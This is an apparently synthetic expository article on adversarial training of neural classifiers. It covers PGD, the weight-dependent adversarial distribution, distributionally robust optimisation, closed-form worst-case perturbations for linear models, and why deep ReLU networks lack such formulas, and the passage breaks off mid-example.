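# Why the adversarial distribution of a deep network is hard to describe while its weights are being trained

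## Worst-case perturbations, adversarial training and the distribution it creates

A neural network that classifies images is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights and written collectively as $\theta$. In each step of ordinary training, a program feeds the network a small batch of labelled examples, computes a loss (a number that grows as the network's answers get worse), works out how the loss would change with each weight, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it. The examples come from a data distribution $D$, which stays the same throughout training. Adversarial training differs only in that, before each step, the program alters the examples to raise the loss as much as a fixed budget permits.

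Adversarial training addresses a weakness in networks that have had only ordinary training. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy shifted the brightness of every pixel in handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, in whichever direction raised the loss. A type of network that errs on about 1% of clean digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered ones. A larger version trained on a mixture of clean and altered digits misclassified 17.9% of altered digits.

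### The norm ball and the inner maximisation

Which alterations count as small is a matter of convention. The usual one fixes a norm, that is, a measure of the size of a vector, and a radius $\epsilon$. The norm ball is the set of all perturbations whose size is at most $\epsilon$:

$$B = \{\delta : \|\delta\| \le \epsilon\}.$$

The L2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels, and the L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one pixel. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, a common setting is L-infinity with $\epsilon = 8/255$, which allows every pixel value to change at once, each by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps. Image work usually also requires the perturbed pixels to stay within the valid brightness range.

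For fixed weights, an input $x$ and its label $y$, the inner maximisation is the problem

$$\max_{\delta \in B} L(\theta, x+\delta, y),$$

and any $\delta$ that attains the maximum is a worst-case perturbation, written $\delta^*(x,y;\theta)$. Averaging the maximum over the data gives the robust risk:

$$R_{\mathrm{rob}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta \in B} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

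*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) takes minimising this quantity, the robust risk, over $\theta$ as the goal of adversarial training. This formulation is attractive because it comes with a guarantee. If the robust risk is close to zero, then on almost every input no perturbation in the ball does much harm, whatever method is used to search for one.

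A deep network gives no direct way of solving the inner maximisation, so in practice an approximate method stands in for it, projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at some point in the ball, often a random one, and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, with the weights held fixed. Under the L-infinity norm it then moves every pixel by a fixed step $\alpha$ in the direction of the gradient's sign and projects the result back into the ball:

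$$\delta_{j+1} = \Pi_B\big(\delta_j + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\delta_j, y)\big).$$

The steps of projected gradient descent climb the loss by descending its negative. Projection here means clipping each pixel's change to the range from $-\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 with $\epsilon = 8$, on the scale from 0 to 255. A pixel that starts unchanged, and whose gradient keeps the same sign throughout, reaches the limit after four steps and stays there. The remaining three steps change only pixels whose gradient changes sign along the way. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues used to alter their digits, takes a single step of size $\epsilon$ from the clean input.

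### One iteration of adversarial training

Suppose the weights at step $t$ are $\theta_t$. A full iteration then runs as follows.

1. Draw a batch of $m$ labelled examples $(x_i, y_i)$ from the training data.
2. With $\theta_t$ fixed, run $k$ steps of PGD on each example and keep the final perturbed input $x_i'$ with its original label.
3. With the $x_i'$ fixed, compute the gradient of the average loss with respect to the weights and take one step against it, with learning rate $\eta$: $$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, \nabla_\theta \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L(\theta_t, x_i', y_i).$$
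4. Throw the perturbed inputs away. The next batch needs new ones, computed against $\theta_{t+1}$.

With $k=7$ each update costs about eight gradient computations where ordinary training needs one.

The gradient in the weight update treats $x_i'$ as a constant, although $x_i'$ depends on $\theta_t$. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that, because the derivative of the sign function is zero or undefined everywhere, a gradient step on their objective does not account for how the perturbations will change with the new weights. They also tried differentiable perturbations, such as small rotations towards the gradient, and found the regularising effect weaker. A later section covers whether a step that ignores this change still lowers the robust risk.

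### The adversarial distribution

The perturbation map takes an input, its label and the weights and returns the perturbed input, $T_\theta(x,y) = x + \delta^*(x,y;\theta)$. The adversarial distribution at $\theta$, written $D_\theta$, is the distribution of $(T_\theta(X,Y),\,Y)$ when $(X,Y)$ is drawn from the data. Tian and Mao (2023) call it the induced distribution in *On Robust Overfitting* and define it with PGD in place of the exact maximum.

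A classifier with one weight shows how $D_w$ can change with the weight while the data and the perturbation ball stay fixed. The score is $wx$, a positive score predicts the label $+1$, and the loss falls as $y\,wx$ grows. The data are two points, $x=2$ with label $+1$ and $x=-2$ with label $-1$, and the ball has radius $\epsilon = 0.5$. If $w$ is positive, the worst perturbation moves both points towards zero, to $1.5$ and $-1.5$, but if $w$ is negative, it moves them away from zero, to $2.5$ and $-2.5$.

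What makes the adversarial distribution worth defining is an identity:

$$R_{\mathrm{rob}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[L(\theta, T_\theta(x,y), y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{(x',y)\sim D_\theta}\big[L(\theta, x', y)\big].$$

The first equality holds because $T_\theta$ sends each input to a point where the loss is greatest, and the second is a change of variables. So the robust risk at $\theta$ equals the ordinary risk at $\theta$ on the distribution $D_\theta$. Tian and Mao observe that each weight update in adversarial training is therefore one step of gradient descent on the ordinary loss, with a sample from $D_{\theta_t}$ as its training data. The method differs from ordinary training only in that the data distribution depends on the current weights $\theta_t$.

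The identity requires the same weights in both places. Take the distribution made at $\theta$ and evaluate other weights $\phi$ on it. The perturbations are still allowed, but they need not be the worst ones for $\phi$, and hence

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x',y)\sim D_\theta}\big[L(\phi, x', y)\big] \le R_{\mathrm{rob}}(\phi).$$

Perturbations computed against one set of weights can do much less damage to a network with different weights. Mądry and colleagues tested their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, which classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, on perturbations from seven-step PGD. Perturbations computed against its own weights reduced accuracy to 50.0%. Those computed against an independently trained copy of the same network reduced it to 64.2%, and those computed against a copy with only ordinary training reduced it to 86.0%. A low loss on perturbations computed against other weights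 is therefore weak evidence of robustness, which is why the training loop has to discard old perturbations.

### What the adversarial distribution is not

Fixing $\epsilon$ fixes the norm ball in which perturbed inputs may lie, but the distribution $D_\theta$ within that ball still depends on the weights. In control experiments, Goodfellow and colleagues trained one network on digits with a random $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ added to each pixel, and another on digits with noise drawn uniformly between those limits. The perturbations came from the same ball as those used in adversarial training, yet the two networks' error rates on adversarial digits were 86.2% and 90.4%, about the same as for a network without any such training. Random noise rarely lands where the loss is high because its component along any given direction is zero on average.

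The adversarial distribution depends on the network's weights. In ordinary dataset shift, the data a network meets in use differ from its training data, perhaps because they come from a new camera or another hospital, but the shift is the same whichever network one deploys. The adversarial distribution more closely resembles those studied in performative prediction, where predictions alter the population they are about, as a published credit score may alter how people borrow. *Performative Prediction* (2023) sets out the field's central device, the distribution map, which assigns to each setting of the model's parameters the data distribution that results from deploying it. The function that takes $\theta$ to $D_\theta$ is a map of this kind. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, makes this connection and equates adversarial training with repeated gradient descent,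 a method that takes each step on the distribution the current parameters have produced. People may react to a credit score in any way, but the adversarial map always maximises the loss that training is meant to reduce, and the theory of adversarial training can use this extra structure.

The distribution of PGD's outputs differs from the distribution of true worst-case perturbations, though papers often use one name for both. PGD returns a point with high loss, but not necessarily the highest. On the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, accuracy was 93.2% against 40 steps of PGD from one start, 91.8% against 100 steps, and 89.3% against 100 steps with 20 restarts. Each drop comes from digits for which the weaker search missed a perturbation that changes the network's answer. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) recorded how many iterations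 a more elaborate variant of PGD took to reach its best value on individual images from CIFAR-10 and a subset of ImageNet. The number varied from image to image, and the default iteration cap in a standard testing package usually stopped the search too early. The paper also found that different solvers, losses and norms produce perturbations with different patterns of sparsity, so two attacks of similar strength may yield visibly different distributions.

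Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around single images. The final losses fell in a narrow range, but the maxima were about as far apart as random points in the ball. PGD may therefore estimate the robust risk quite well while giving little information about where the exact maximisers are. They grant that isolated, much higher maxima could exist. When PGD's outputs replace the exact maximisers, the ordinary risk on the perturbed data is a lower bound on the robust risk. When PGD starts at random, it produces a spread of outputs even for a single input at fixed weights.

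The last confusion comes from a name. Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, replace the single perturbation of each input by a probability distribution $p_i$ over the ball, and choose $p_i$ to maximise the expected loss. Left at that, the change achieves nothing. An average of losses cannot exceed the largest of them, so the best $p_i$ puts all its mass on a maximiser and the method turns back into adversarial training. They therefore add a reward for spread, and the inner problem becomes

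$$\max_{p_i}\; \mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p_i}\big[L(\theta, x_i+\delta, y_i)\big] + \lambda H(p_i),$$

where $H$ is the entropy and $\lambda$ sets its weight. In the simplest version they write $\delta = \epsilon\tanh(u)$, with $u$ drawn from a Gaussian whose mean and variances the program fits afresh for each input by gradient ascent. The result is more varied than what PGD finds: over 100 test images, perturbed versions of the same image lay an average L2 distance of 1.95 apart, against 1.56 for PGD with random restarts, at a similar strength of attack. But $p_i$ is a distribution over the perturbations of one input, and the program chooses it. $D_\theta$ is a distribution over the whole population of perturbed inputs, and it follows from the data and the weights with nothing left to choose, except where several perturbations tie for worst.

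### From points to distributions

For a single input, maximising the expected loss over all distributions on the ball gives the same value as maximising the loss over points. The average loss cannot exceed the maximum, and a distribution concentrated on the maximising point, the collapse that Dong and colleagues had to prevent, attains it. The same reasoning applies to the population, so minimising the robust risk is a form of distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the expected loss under the worst distribution in some neighbourhood of the data.

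The neighbourhood in question contains every distribution $Q$ that one can make from $D$ by moving probability mass, label unchanged, with no bit of it travelling farther than $\epsilon$. Mathematicians call it a ball in the infinity-Wasserstein distance. The claim is that

$$\max_{Q} \mathbb{E}_{(x',y)\sim Q}\big[L(\theta,x',y)\big] = R_{\mathrm{rob}}(\theta).$$

Each bit of mass in any such $Q$ came from some $x$ at most $\epsilon$ away, so its loss is at most the worst loss in the ball around that $x$. Averaging shows that the left side cannot exceed the right. The left side is also at least as large as the right, because $D_\theta$ is itself a permitted $Q$ ($T_\theta$ moves no input farther than $\epsilon$) and, by the identity above, its expected loss is exactly the robust risk. So the adversarial distribution maximises expected loss over the whole neighbourhood.

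*The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (Pydi and Jog, 2022) gives the general proof. It compares four definitions of adversarial risk from the literature, in which the adversary picks the worst point for each input, a deterministic map, a random rule, or a new distribution within the infinity-Wasserstein ball. A map is a special case of a random rule, and any random rule that respects the budget produces a distribution in the ball, so the risk under the last three definitions can only stay the same or increase in that order. All four risks are equal if the loss is upper semi-continuous in the input (it may jump up at a point, but not down), and then some map attains the maximum. A standard network meets this condition because its loss is continuous in its input. For less regular losses, the worst-case loss may not be measurable in the usual sense, and much of the paper is about fixing this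 problem.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a long treatment of the wider field, approaches the problem through its dual. The dual applies a penalty $\lambda$ to any mass that moves farther than $\epsilon$, then chooses $\lambda$ to minimize the worst case. As $\lambda$ grows, moving mass beyond $\epsilon$ no longer increases the penalized loss, which leaves the expected worst loss within each ball of radius $\epsilon$.

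The choice of distance matters because a Wasserstein distance of finite order limits only a kind of average of how far the inputs move. With an average budget of 0.1, for instance, one could move a tenth of the inputs by a whole unit and leave the rest alone. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) shows that Wasserstein balls of finite order therefore give only an upper bound on the robust risk.

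Distributionally robust problems also supply cases in which the worst distribution is perfectly easy to write down. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* describes one in which it does not even move. If an uncertain quantity lies in a known interval, with known mean and mean absolute deviation, and the loss is convex in it, then the same three-point distribution is worst for every decision, and the problem reduces to ordinary minimisation on fixed data. In another example it moves by a formula. Let $z$ be the demand for a product, measured from its mean, with known variance $\sigma^2$, and let the loss be the unmet demand $\max(z-a,0)$ when a shop stocks $a$. The worst distribution has two points, at

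$$a - \sqrt{a^2+\sigma^2} \quad\text{and}\quad a + \sqrt{a^2+\sigma^2}.$$

With $\sigma=1$ and $a=0$ these are $-1$ and $1$, equally likely. When $a=1$ they are about $-0.41$, with probability 0.85, and $2.41$, with probability 0.15. The worst case depends on the decision here, as it does in adversarial training, but it is still easy to describe, so this dependence alone does not make an adversarial distribution hard to describe.

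The worst case can be made tractable in classification too, if the classifier doesn't have to be a network. Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, remark that the complexity, non-convexity and non-linearity of neural networks make the min-max problem hard to understand, and that theorists have responded by letting the classifier be any measurable function, with a loss linear in its output probabilities. In that setting they prove, under regularity conditions, that the optimal attack is unique and that the attack computed from a sample converges to the one for the population. Their attack is a distribution, as $D_\theta$ is, but it is the adversary's half of an equilibrium with the best possible classifier, and it depends on the data and the cost of moving them. It carries no information about the distribution a particular network faces at step $t$ of its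 training, when its weights are far from optimal.

### The argument for the difficulty

Drawing samples from the adversarial distribution is easy enough, up to the errors of PGD; the training loop does it at every step. Describing it means something more, namely saying what $D_{\theta_t}$ looks like as a function of the data, the starting weights and $t$, without running the training to find out. The case for thinking this hard in a deep network rests on four premises:

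1. The worst-case perturbation of an input has no formula.
2. It depends on the weights.
3. It can jump when the weights change, so that a tiny update may send it to a distant part of the norm ball.
4. The next update of the weights depends on it in turn.

Each premise rules out a way to simplify the problem. If there were a formula for the worst-case perturbations, as there is for linear models, $D_\theta$ would be a known function of the weights, and one could substitute it into the training equations and try to solve them. If the perturbations did not depend on the weights, adversarial training would be ordinary training on one perturbed dataset. If they changed only a little when the weights changed, a good description at one step would need only a small correction at the next. And if the perturbations did not affect how the weights changed, one could work out the path of the weights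 first and then find the distribution at any point along it.

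## Linear models, where the worst-case perturbation has a formula

When the model is linear, the worst-case perturbation has a formula, and we can use it to write down the whole adversarial distribution for any given weights. A linear classifier for two classes, labelled $+1$ and $-1$, computes a score $w^\top x + b$ and predicts the score's sign. The margin, $m = y(w^\top x + b)$, is the true label $y$ times the score, and a positive margin means a correct prediction. The usual losses, such as the logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-m})$, and the hinge loss, $\max(0, 1-m)$, depend on the input only through the margin and never increase as it grows.

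### The dual-norm formula

Adding $\delta$ to the input changes the margin by $y\,w^\top\delta$. The worst perturbation makes this change as negative as the ball allows, whatever the exact shape of the loss. A vector of size one has an inner product with $w$ of at most $\|w\|_*$, the dual norm of $w$, and some vector attains that value. A perturbation of size $\epsilon$ can therefore lower the margin by $\epsilon\|w\|_*$ and no further. The label only decides between a vector and its negative, and the ball contains both. Hence

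$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} \ell\big(y(w^\top(x+\delta)+b)\big) = \ell\big(y(w^\top x+b) - \epsilon\|w\|_*\big).$$

Goodfellow and colleagues used the L-infinity case for logistic regression, where the fast gradient sign method finds the exact maximiser. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (Chalasani, Chen and colleagues, 2020) states this result for every loss that is non-increasing in the margin. The table gives the maximiser for each of the three norms, with the numbers for $w=(3,-4)$, label $+1$ and $\epsilon=0.5$.

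| Norm of the ball | Worst-case perturbation | Dual norm of $w$ | Perturbation in the example | Fall in the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | $-\epsilon y\, w/\lVert w\rVert_2$ | L2 norm, 5 | $(-0.3,\ 0.4)$ | 2.5 |
| L-infinity | $-\epsilon y\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$ | L1 norm, 7 | $(-0.5,\ 0.5)$ | 3.5 |
| L1 | $-\epsilon y\,\mathrm{sign}(w_j)$ in coordinate $j$ only, where $w_j$ is the largest weight in absolute value | L-infinity norm, 4 | $(0,\ 0.5)$ | 2 |

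Under L2, the worst-case perturbation is proportional to the weights. Under L-infinity, each coordinate has its own budget and changes by the full amount. Under L1, the coordinates share one budget, which all goes to the coordinate with the largest absolute weight. An input with margin 3 would still be classified correctly after the L2 and L1 perturbations, but not after the L-infinity one. The worst-case perturbation is unique under L2 unless $w$ is zero. Under L-infinity, it is not unique if some weight is zero, because that coordinate can move anywhere in its range. Under L1, it is not unique if several weights tie for the largest absolute value, because their coordinates can share the budget in any proportion.

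None of these perturbations depends on the input $x$. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of clean digits and 99% of digits perturbed with $\epsilon=0.25$. The attack adds a single pattern of $+0.25$ and $-0.25$ to every digit of one kind and subtracts it from every digit of the other. It works because the fall in the margin is a sum over all pixels, so it grows with their number even though no pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$.

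### Two classes that move without changing shape

Since every input of a class receives the same perturbation, the class moves as a rigid body. Suppose the positive class is Gaussian with mean $\mu_+$ and covariance $\Sigma_+$, and the negative class is Gaussian with mean $\mu_-$ and covariance $\Sigma_-$. Write $\hat w = w/\|w\|_2$ for the unit weight vector. Adding a constant to a Gaussian variable shifts its mean and leaves its covariance alone, so under L2 the adversarial distribution is

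$$X' \mid y=+1 \;\sim\; N(\mu_+ - \epsilon\hat w,\ \Sigma_+), \qquad X' \mid y=-1 \;\sim\; N(\mu_- + \epsilon\hat w,\ \Sigma_-).$$

With $w=(3,-4)$, $\epsilon=0.5$ and class means at $(1.5,-2)$ and $(-1.5,2)$, the means move to $(1.2,-1.6)$ and $(-1.2,1.6)$, and their distance shrinks from 5 to 4. The classes move closer together whenever the classifier orders their means correctly and the means start far enough apart, as in this example. If $w$ points the wrong way, the classes move apart, as the two points did with the one-weight classifier.

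Two Gaussians and one direction therefore fully describe this distribution, which does not depend on the length of $w$ or the intercept $b$. The Gaussian assumption only makes the result easy to write, since classes of any shape shift in the same way. Under L-infinity the direction is one of finitely many sign patterns (if no weight is zero), and under L1 it is a single signed coordinate, so the distribution can stay fixed as the weights change and then suddenly jump. If pixels must stay within the valid brightness range, the shift depends on the input, because an almost white pixel cannot brighten by the full $\epsilon$. For L-infinity, shifting each pixel and clipping it to that range still gives the exact maximiser.

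In *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018) describe adversarial training of a linear classifier as a translation of the data relative to the loss. If $d(x)$ is the signed distance of $x$ from the decision boundary, the perturbation turns the margin $\|w\|_2\, y\,d(x)$ into $\|w\|_2\,(y\,d(x)-\epsilon)$. They also point out that the formula in Goodfellow and colleagues' paper omits the label from the perturbation. Without the label, the perturbation would move both classes in the same direction, and one class would become easier to classify because it moved away from the boundary.

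The translation also shows which features, or input coordinates, stop being useful. If the data are centred, feature $i$ has mean $a_i$ in the positive class and $-a_i$ in the negative class. Chalasani and colleagues call $a_i$ the feature's directed strength. The L-infinity perturbation changes it to $a_i - \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)$. With $\epsilon=0.25$, a feature with strength 0.1 and a positive weight ends up with strength $-0.15$, so it points to the wrong class on the adversarial distribution. Chalasani and colleagues prove that a training step shrinks, on average, the weight of a weak feature that is independent of the others given the label. The shrinkage is greater the further $\epsilon$ exceeds the feature's strength. Their proof covers single-layer models, and they expected the general deep case to be quite difficult.

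### Regression cuts the distribution in two

In linear regression the label is a number, the prediction is $w^\top x$ (leaving out the intercept), and the loss is the square of the residual $r = y - w^\top x$. Errors in both directions now cost something, so the worst perturbation pushes the prediction further in whichever direction it is already wrong. Under L2,

$$\delta^* = -\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(r)\,\hat w, \qquad \max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon}\big(y - w^\top(x+\delta)\big)^2 = \big(|r| + \epsilon\|w\|_2\big)^2.$$

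*Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) proves a theorem that covers both regression and classification. A perturbation can produce any score within $\epsilon\|w\|_*$ of the original score. Any convex loss reaches its maximum over this interval at one of the two ends, so only those need to be compared. Which end is worse depends on the label in classification and on the sign of the residual in regression.

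With a single input, $w=2$ and $\epsilon=0.5$, the prediction at $x=1$ is 2. If the label is 3, the worst-case perturbation moves the input to $0.5$, which lowers the prediction to 1 and increases the residual from 1 to 2. If the label is 1, it moves the input to $1.5$, and the residual goes from $-1$ to $-2$. The two examples start with the same input but move in opposite directions because their labels differ.

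In the joint space of inputs and labels, the regression hyperplane $y=w^\top x$ divides the population distribution in two. The perturbation moves the part above the hyperplane by $-\epsilon\hat w$ and the part below it by $+\epsilon\hat w$, which leaves an empty band where no residual is smaller than $\epsilon\|w\|_2$ in absolute value. Jointly Gaussian data do not stay Gaussian, because each part is a truncated Gaussian. If the Gaussian data are centred and $w$ is the least-squares solution, the residual is independent of the input, so the perturbed inputs without their labels form an equal mixture of two copies of the original input Gaussian with centres $2\epsilon$ apart. The description of the perturbed distribution is still exact and short, but it now depends on all of $w$ and not just its direction, because the length of $w$ also affects where the hyperplane lies.

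### Three or more classes

With $K$ classes a linear model has one weight vector $w_k$ per class, and the standard cross-entropy loss for an example of class $y$ is

$$\log\Big(1+\sum_{j\neq y} e^{(w_j-w_y)^\top x}\Big).$$

With two classes, the sum has one term and the dual-norm formula applies. With three, a perturbation changes two exponents at once, and the direction that most increases one usually isn't the direction that most increases the other. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that generally no single perturbation aligns with the weight vectors of all the classes.

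Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, find that for three or more classes the worst-case loss remains convex in the weights but has kinks, and that a unified expression for it is difficult to write. Kinks alone would not prevent a formula, since the L1 norm in the binary formula has one wherever a weight passes through zero. What has gone is the single direction. Under L2 the condition for a maximum reads

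$$\delta = \epsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}, \qquad g = \sum_{j\neq y} p_j(x+\delta)\,(w_j-w_y),$$

where $p_j(x+\delta)$ is the probability that the model assigns to class $j$ at the perturbed input. The unknown $\delta$ appears on both sides, so this is an equation to solve afresh for each input, and it can have several solutions of which only one is the worst.

A one-dimensional example shows the effect on the distribution. Suppose the three classes have scores $0$, $2x-2$ and $-2x-2$, so the model predicts the first class for $x$ between $-1$ and $1$. The loss on an example of the first class grows with the distance of $x$ from zero, so the worst perturbation pushes $x=0.3$ to the right and $x=-0.3$ to the left. Examples of the same class now move in different directions, unlike in the two-class case, even though the model is still linear and the examples have the same label.

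A different loss keeps the formula for any number of classes. If the loss depends only on the largest score gap between a wrong class and the right one, one can exchange the two maximisations, and the worst gap is

$$\max_{j\neq y}\big[(w_j-w_y)^\top x + \epsilon\|w_j-w_y\|_*\big].$$

Each class then splits into at most $K-1$ pieces, one for each wrong class, and under L2 every point in a piece moves by the same vector. Cross-entropy blends these directions in proportions that depend on the input. Lacking an exact expression, Liu and colleagues use a lower bound, which they get by perturbing towards the wrong class whose weight vector differs most from that of the right class in the dual norm. This bound has a formula, and they use it to argue that beyond some $\epsilon$ the best weights are zero, so the classifier assigns every class the same probability.

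### Adversarial training as a norm penalty

In the binary formula, $\epsilon\|w\|_*$ resembles a regularisation penalty, a term added to a loss to discourage large weights. For L-infinity perturbations, it is a multiple of the L1 norm of the weights, like the penalty in Lasso regression. For L2 perturbations, it is a multiple of the L2 norm, which ridge regression squares in its penalty. But adversarial training puts the term inside the loss, so its effect depends on how well the model fits, whereas an ordinary penalty is added outside the loss and doesn't depend on the fit.

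For the hinge loss, Tian (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models*, uses the inequality

$$\max\big(0,\,1-m+\epsilon\|w\|_*\big) \;\le\; \max(0,\,1-m) + \epsilon\|w\|_*,$$

whose right side, averaged over the training data, is the objective of a support vector machine, a classical linear classifier. With $w=(3,-4)$ and $\epsilon=0.5$ under L2, the norm term is 2.5. For an example with margin 0 both sides equal 3.5. For one with margin 5 the left side is zero while the right side is still 2.5. Goodfellow and colleagues drew the general conclusion that the penalty can fade once the model is confident enough, which an ordinary L1 penalty cannot do.

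Galloway and colleagues objected that the penalty fades only for predictions that are confident and correct, and that it did not disappear when they trained on 3s and 7s with $\epsilon=0.25$. Scaling $w$ and $b$ up by a factor $c$ multiplies $m-\epsilon\|w\|_*$ by $c$. If an example lies farther than $\epsilon$ from the decision boundary, this quantity is positive and larger weights shrink its loss toward zero, but if the example lies closer, larger weights increase its loss. Whether the penalty fades therefore depends on how much of the data the classifier can keep more than $\epsilon$ from the boundary.

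In regression one can expand the square:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(|r_i|+\epsilon\|w\|_*\big)^2 = \frac1n\sum_i r_i^2 \;+\; 2\epsilon\|w\|_*\,\frac1n\sum_i|r_i| \;+\; \epsilon^2\|w\|_*^2.$$

The middle term multiplies the norm by the average absolute residual, so the penalty is strong when the fit is poor and weak when it is good. Choosing the Lasso penalty with guarantees requires knowing how noisy the labels are, because noisier labels need a larger penalty. Ribeiro and colleagues show that for L-infinity adversarial training, a suitable $\epsilon$ does not depend on the noise level. On a dataset of 442 diabetes patients with ten variables each, this training and Lasso gave almost indistinguishable coefficients as the radius and the penalty varied.

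The methods part ways when there are more features than examples and a linear model can fit the training data exactly. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that, if the examples are linearly independent, adversarial training then selects the exact fit with the smallest dual norm for every $\epsilon$ up to a positive threshold. Ridge regression reaches an exact fit only in the limit as its penalty goes to zero. They explain the difference with a single example that has $\|x\|_2=1$ and $y=1$. The best weights have the form $w=\alpha x$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and the square root of the worst-case loss under L2 is

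$$(1-\alpha)+\epsilon\alpha.$$

This is a straight line in $\alpha$. For $\epsilon<1$ it is lowest at $\alpha=1$, the exact fit, and for $\epsilon>1$ it is lowest at $\alpha=0$, where the model ignores its input. Ridge regression on the same example gives $\alpha=1/(1+\lambda)$, which is strictly between 0 and 1 for any positive penalty $\lambda$. With more data, the exact fit and the zero solution have separate thresholds, and other solutions are optimal when $\epsilon$ is between them. In simulations with 60 examples and 200 features, the training error dropped abruptly to zero at the predicted threshold.

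When a linear model fits the training data exactly, every residual is zero, so every training example lies on the cut and a push in either direction raises its loss by the same amount. Any assignment of directions to the $n$ examples is then a worst case. The formula still gives the exact worst-case loss at these weights, which are the ones training is meant to find, but it no longer determines a single perturbed training set.

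Adversarial training resembles a penalty less closely in deep networks than in linear models. Chalasani and colleagues measured how many input features matter to a model's predictions by using attribution scores, which estimate each feature's contribution. In logistic regression, an L1 penalty concentrated these scores on few features almost as well as L-infinity adversarial training did. In deep convolutional networks, the L1 penalty was significantly worse at concentrating them at comparable accuracy.

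### Perturbations that leave the true label unchanged

The adversarial distribution keeps the original label on every perturbed input, even if the perturbation moves the input across the true class boundary. Galloway and colleagues saw this in their digits, where a large $\epsilon$ and a nearly ideal boundary produced training examples that belonged to the opposite class. In *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026) define attacks that avoid this problem. They assume that a true linear score $w_\star^\top x$ generates the labels, and they call an attack consistent if it changes the model's prediction but not the true score. Since the score is linear, this means $w_\star^\top\delta=0$, so the perturbation $\delta$ can only move the input parallel to the true boundary.

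The constrained problem also has a formula. Under L2, a consistent perturbation can lower the margin only through the component of $w$ perpendicular to $w_\star$, and a consistent attack on $x$ exists exactly when $\epsilon$ times the length of that component is at least $|w^\top x|$. For other norms, the distance from $w$ to the line through $w_\star$, measured in the dual norm, takes the place of that length. In the earlier example, $w=(3,-4)$ and $\epsilon=0.5$. If the true weights point along $(1,-1)$, the component of $w$ perpendicular to them is $(-0.5,-0.5)$, with length about 0.71. The worst consistent perturbation for label $+1$ is then about $(0.35, 0.35)$, which lowers the margin by only 0.35, compared with 2.5 for the unrestricted perturbation.

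For Gaussian inputs, Vilucchio and colleagues give the exact probability that a consistent attack exists. If the two inputs in the example are independent standard Gaussians, this probability is about 6%, compared with 38% for an unrestricted attack. When the true labels have no noise, requiring consistency has the same effect on the robust error (the error rate under worst-case perturbations) as shrinking the radius. In this example, the radius would shrink from 0.5 to about 0.07.

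The two measures disagree most about a perfect classifier. If $w$ points exactly along $w_\star$, no consistent attack exists, but the ordinary robust error still counts every input within $\epsilon$ of the true boundary as a failure, which is 38% of the inputs in the example. As a model learns the true direction, more of each perturbation goes into changing the right answer. A classifier learned from limited data rarely matches that direction exactly. Under the paper's assumptions, even the statistically best estimator stays slightly misaligned at any finite ratio of examples to dimensions, so consistent attacks never disappear. The definition of a consistent attack is deliberately strict and excludes perturbations that change the true score without changing the label. The vulnerability to label-preserving perturbations therefore lies between the consistent error and the ordinary robust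 error.

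## Why a deep network's worst-case perturbation has no formula

A linear classifier's score falls fastest in the same direction everywhere, so the same worst-case perturbation works for every input of a class. That direction varies with the input in a deep network. In the most studied kind of network, each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, then applies $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$, which is linear on each side of zero. As long as no unit's $z$ changes sign, the network is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The input space therefore splits into linear regions, one for each pattern of active ($z>0$) and inactive units that some input produces. With $n$ hidden units, there are up to $2^n$ such patterns.

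Suppose the weights are fixed, there are two classes, and the label is $+1$. The worst-case perturbation then minimises the score over the norm ball. Within a region $S$ the score is $w_S^\top x + b_S$, and minimising it over the part of the ball inside $S$ is a convex problem, which standard software solves efficiently. If the ball lies inside a single region, the dual-norm formula still holds with $w_S$ in place of $w$. If the ball meets more than one region, *Just-In-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks* (2025) finds the exact minimum by solving one such problem for each region and taking the lowest answer, which can mean comparing thousands of candidates.

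Gradient ascent does not avoid this comparison. It would if the loss were concave in the input, because every local maximum would then be a global one. Within a region, however, the usual losses are convex in the input because they are convex functions of a linear score. The loss therefore reaches its maximum over each piece of the ball on the edge of that piece, and ascent can stop at a point on one edge where the loss is higher than at nearby points but lower than at a distant point on another edge.

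### A gradient that points away from the maximiser

Two hidden units and one input are enough for this to happen. Let the score be

$$f(x) = 3 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x+1) - 8\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x-0.5),$$

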